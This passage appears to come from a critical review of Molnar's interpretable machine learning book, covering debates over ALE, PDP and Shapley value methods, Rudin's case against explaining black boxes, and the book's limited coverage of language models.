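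Grömping says that Apley and Zhu claim ALE correctly splits a model into the contributions of its features if the model adds the contributions, or if it multiplies them and the features are uncorrelated. The example fits neither case. PDPs have a similar property for models that only multiply contributions, even if the features are correlated. In the first two editions, Molnar wrote that ALE isolates the pure effect of a feature and blocks the effects of correlated ones. This claim is too strong if the features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

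Grömping makes the same point with a more realistic model, in which the expected outcome is 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂. The PDP for x₂ has a slope of 0.5 however strongly the two features are correlated, but the ALE slope depends on the correlation. With a correlation of −0.9, her formulas give an ALE slope of 0.86 when x₂ is 40 and 0.14 when it is 60. With a correlation of +0.9, the two slopes are reversed. She finds this "quite counter-intuitive" for a plot that is supposed to show the effect of x₂ alone, and concludes that ALE plots are defective.

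Her simulations support Molnar more than this verdict suggests. She trained two random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 simulated data points with a correlation of −0.9. Both explained 95.3% of the variation in the training data. But over a grid that included combinations absent from the data, their mean squared errors were 336 and 133, compared with 0.04 for a correctly specified linear model. For the worse forest, the PDP was almost flat because it averaged in these poor predictions. The ALE curve rose at roughly the correct rate in the middle of the range. People mostly use these plots on models like random forests, so Molnar's preference for ALE is reasonable in practice, despite his poor choice of word.

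Researchers still disagree about this. Okoli, in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023), recommends ALE because its values are unaffected by interactions between variables. This is nearly the opposite of Grömping's finding and does not hold in the example above. Okoli cites Molnar's book on the method's speed. Another textbook chapter, Packt's *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) plots*, also describes the plots as unbiased, but by this it means that the method does not assume features are uncorrelated, which is a weaker claim and easier to defend. Grömping's report has had some influence on teaching, since the course slides *Feature Influence* refer students to it for how ALE relates to the coefficients of a linear model.

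Grömping recommends drawing PDPs together with the curves for individual data points and the model's actual predictions, to show where no data support the curve. If features are strongly correlated, she suggests a separate PDP for each group of similar cases. Molnar takes a very similar approach in the third edition's *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* chapter, though he doesn't cite her. His plot for all penguins suggests that heavier birds are less likely to be female. When he splits it by species, the pattern holds for Adelie and Gentoo penguins, but weight makes little difference for Chinstraps. The chapter now has a warning box about correlated features, and Molnar calls the assumption of independence "the biggest issue" with the method. He presents ALE as one solution, which is a fairer description than "unbiased".

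### The case against explaining black boxes

Other critics object to the whole approach that most of the book teaches. The best known is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who wrote *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). She criticises the field in general, not Molnar's book. She worries that the field has "strayed away from the needs of real problems", and she thinks the word "explanation" is itself misleading. Molnar had a similar doubt when he dropped *Explainable AI* as his title.

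Rudin argues that an explanation separate from the model cannot be completely faithful to it. If it were, it would do everything the model does, and nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a person refused a loan can't tell which group their case is in. Rudin also denies that a readable model usually has to be less accurate. For tabular data with meaningful features, she says, a carefully built one often predicts about as well as a black box.

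The argument about faithfulness applies most strongly to LIME, which replaces the black box with a simpler model. It applies less to PDPs or permutation feature importance, which summarise the model's behaviour without imitating it. These summaries can still mislead. Molnar himself gives the example of a feature that raises the prediction for half the cases and lowers it for the rest. The PDP can then be flat, and an analyst might conclude that the feature does nothing.

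Molnar does not accept Rudin's general conclusion. In the third edition's *Introduction*, he writes that data scientists have told him they use simple models because their bosses won't accept black boxes, and he asks what happens if the complex models predict better. His SHAP book has a section on the limitations of inherently interpretable models, and in the title of the next section he calls model-agnostic interpretation "the answer". Rudin would reply that Molnar is assuming a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that often doesn't exist.

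Testing on each dataset can settle this part of the disagreement. A bank can train both kinds of model and compare their errors, and if the readable one is as good, it has little reason to use the other. Rudin's case is therefore strongest for tabular data, which most of Molnar's book covers. It is weaker when the person who needs the explanation didn't choose the model, as when a regulator has to examine a system that a bank already uses.

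Molnar has conceded much of this in his research. He and eight co-authors wrote *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), a paper about how analysts misuse the methods in his book. The pitfalls include using a complex model when a simple one would do, interpreting a model that predicts badly on new data, ignoring the dependence between features, leaving out the uncertainty of an estimate, and reading a model's behaviour as cause and effect in the world. Molnar and his co-authors treat these mostly as errors that a careful analyst can avoid, whereas Rudin would rather not rely on the methods at all when the stakes are high.

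Giles Hooker, the second examiner of Molnar's doctoral thesis, had also criticised some of these methods. In a co-written paper, he argued that researchers should stop permuting features because shuffling them forces a model to make predictions for unrealistic data. *Limitations of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2020), a free online book, covers similar problems with PDPs, ALE, permutation feature importance and LIME.

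### Problems with Shapley values

Shapley values have a sound mathematical basis, but an analyst who uses them has to decide how to handle features withheld from the model. The usual method replaces their values with random ones from the data. The alternative uses only values that are plausible given the remaining features. The two methods can give very different answers.

Suppose again that two features are always equal, but that the model now ignores the second and predicts the value of the first. The average prediction is 0.5, and the prediction for a case where both features are 0.9 is 0.9, which leaves a gap of 0.4 to divide between the features. With random values, the first feature gets all 0.4. With plausible values, knowing either feature reveals the other, so whichever comes first gets 0.4 and the other gets nothing. Each feature therefore averages 0.2 over the two orders, even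 though the model never uses the second.

Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi published this objection in 2020, as did Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum. Both groups were writing about the method, not Molnar's book, and he cites them in a warning box in the SHAP chapter. Random values avoid the problem but create unrealistic data points, which are also a problem for PDPs. The better choice depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether a model uses an applicant's sex would not want sex to receive credit merely because it is correlated with income, but someone who wants to know what information a feature carries might prefer the plausible values.

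In an earlier version of the chapter, Molnar also warned that people can produce misleading SHAP explanations on purpose. A dishonest developer can train a model to detect the artificial data points that SHAP creates and make fair predictions for them, while discriminating against real applicants.

These problems make one of Molnar's earlier claims look too generous. In the second edition, he suggested that where the law requires explanations, Shapley values might be the only legally compliant method, because they have a solid theory and distribute effects fairly, though he added that he was not a lawyer. But the theory guarantees a fair distribution only after someone has chosen how to fill in the missing features, and in the example above, two defensible choices lead to different answers about whether the second feature matters at all. It is hard to see why a court would accept either one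 as the only lawful explanation.

### What the book leaves out

Molnar has always been open that the book concentrates on tabular data and established methods, so a reader who complains that a technique from last year is missing is objecting to a deliberate choice. Because of that choice, most of the chapters from 2018 are still useful, which would not be true of a survey of that year's newest papers. But it also means the book will always be somewhat behind, and a Goodreads reviewer wrote in September 2025 that the papers it covers were state of the art "for the time".

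The book's largest gap today is in its coverage of large language models. The part on neural networks includes methods for looking inside them, such as feature visualisation, which produces images that strongly activate part of a network, and network dissection, which matches parts of a network to concepts that people recognise. But these chapters are mostly about image classifiers, and no chapter is devoted to the internals of language models.

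Some of the book's methods do work on text. An analyst can treat the words of a prompt as the players in a Shapley calculation and estimate how much each one contributed to the output. The estimates show which words mattered but not what the model did with them. Molnar's SHAP book has a chapter on explaining language models. Readers can request more on the subject on GitHub, where Molnar welcomes suggestions but doesn't promise to add them.
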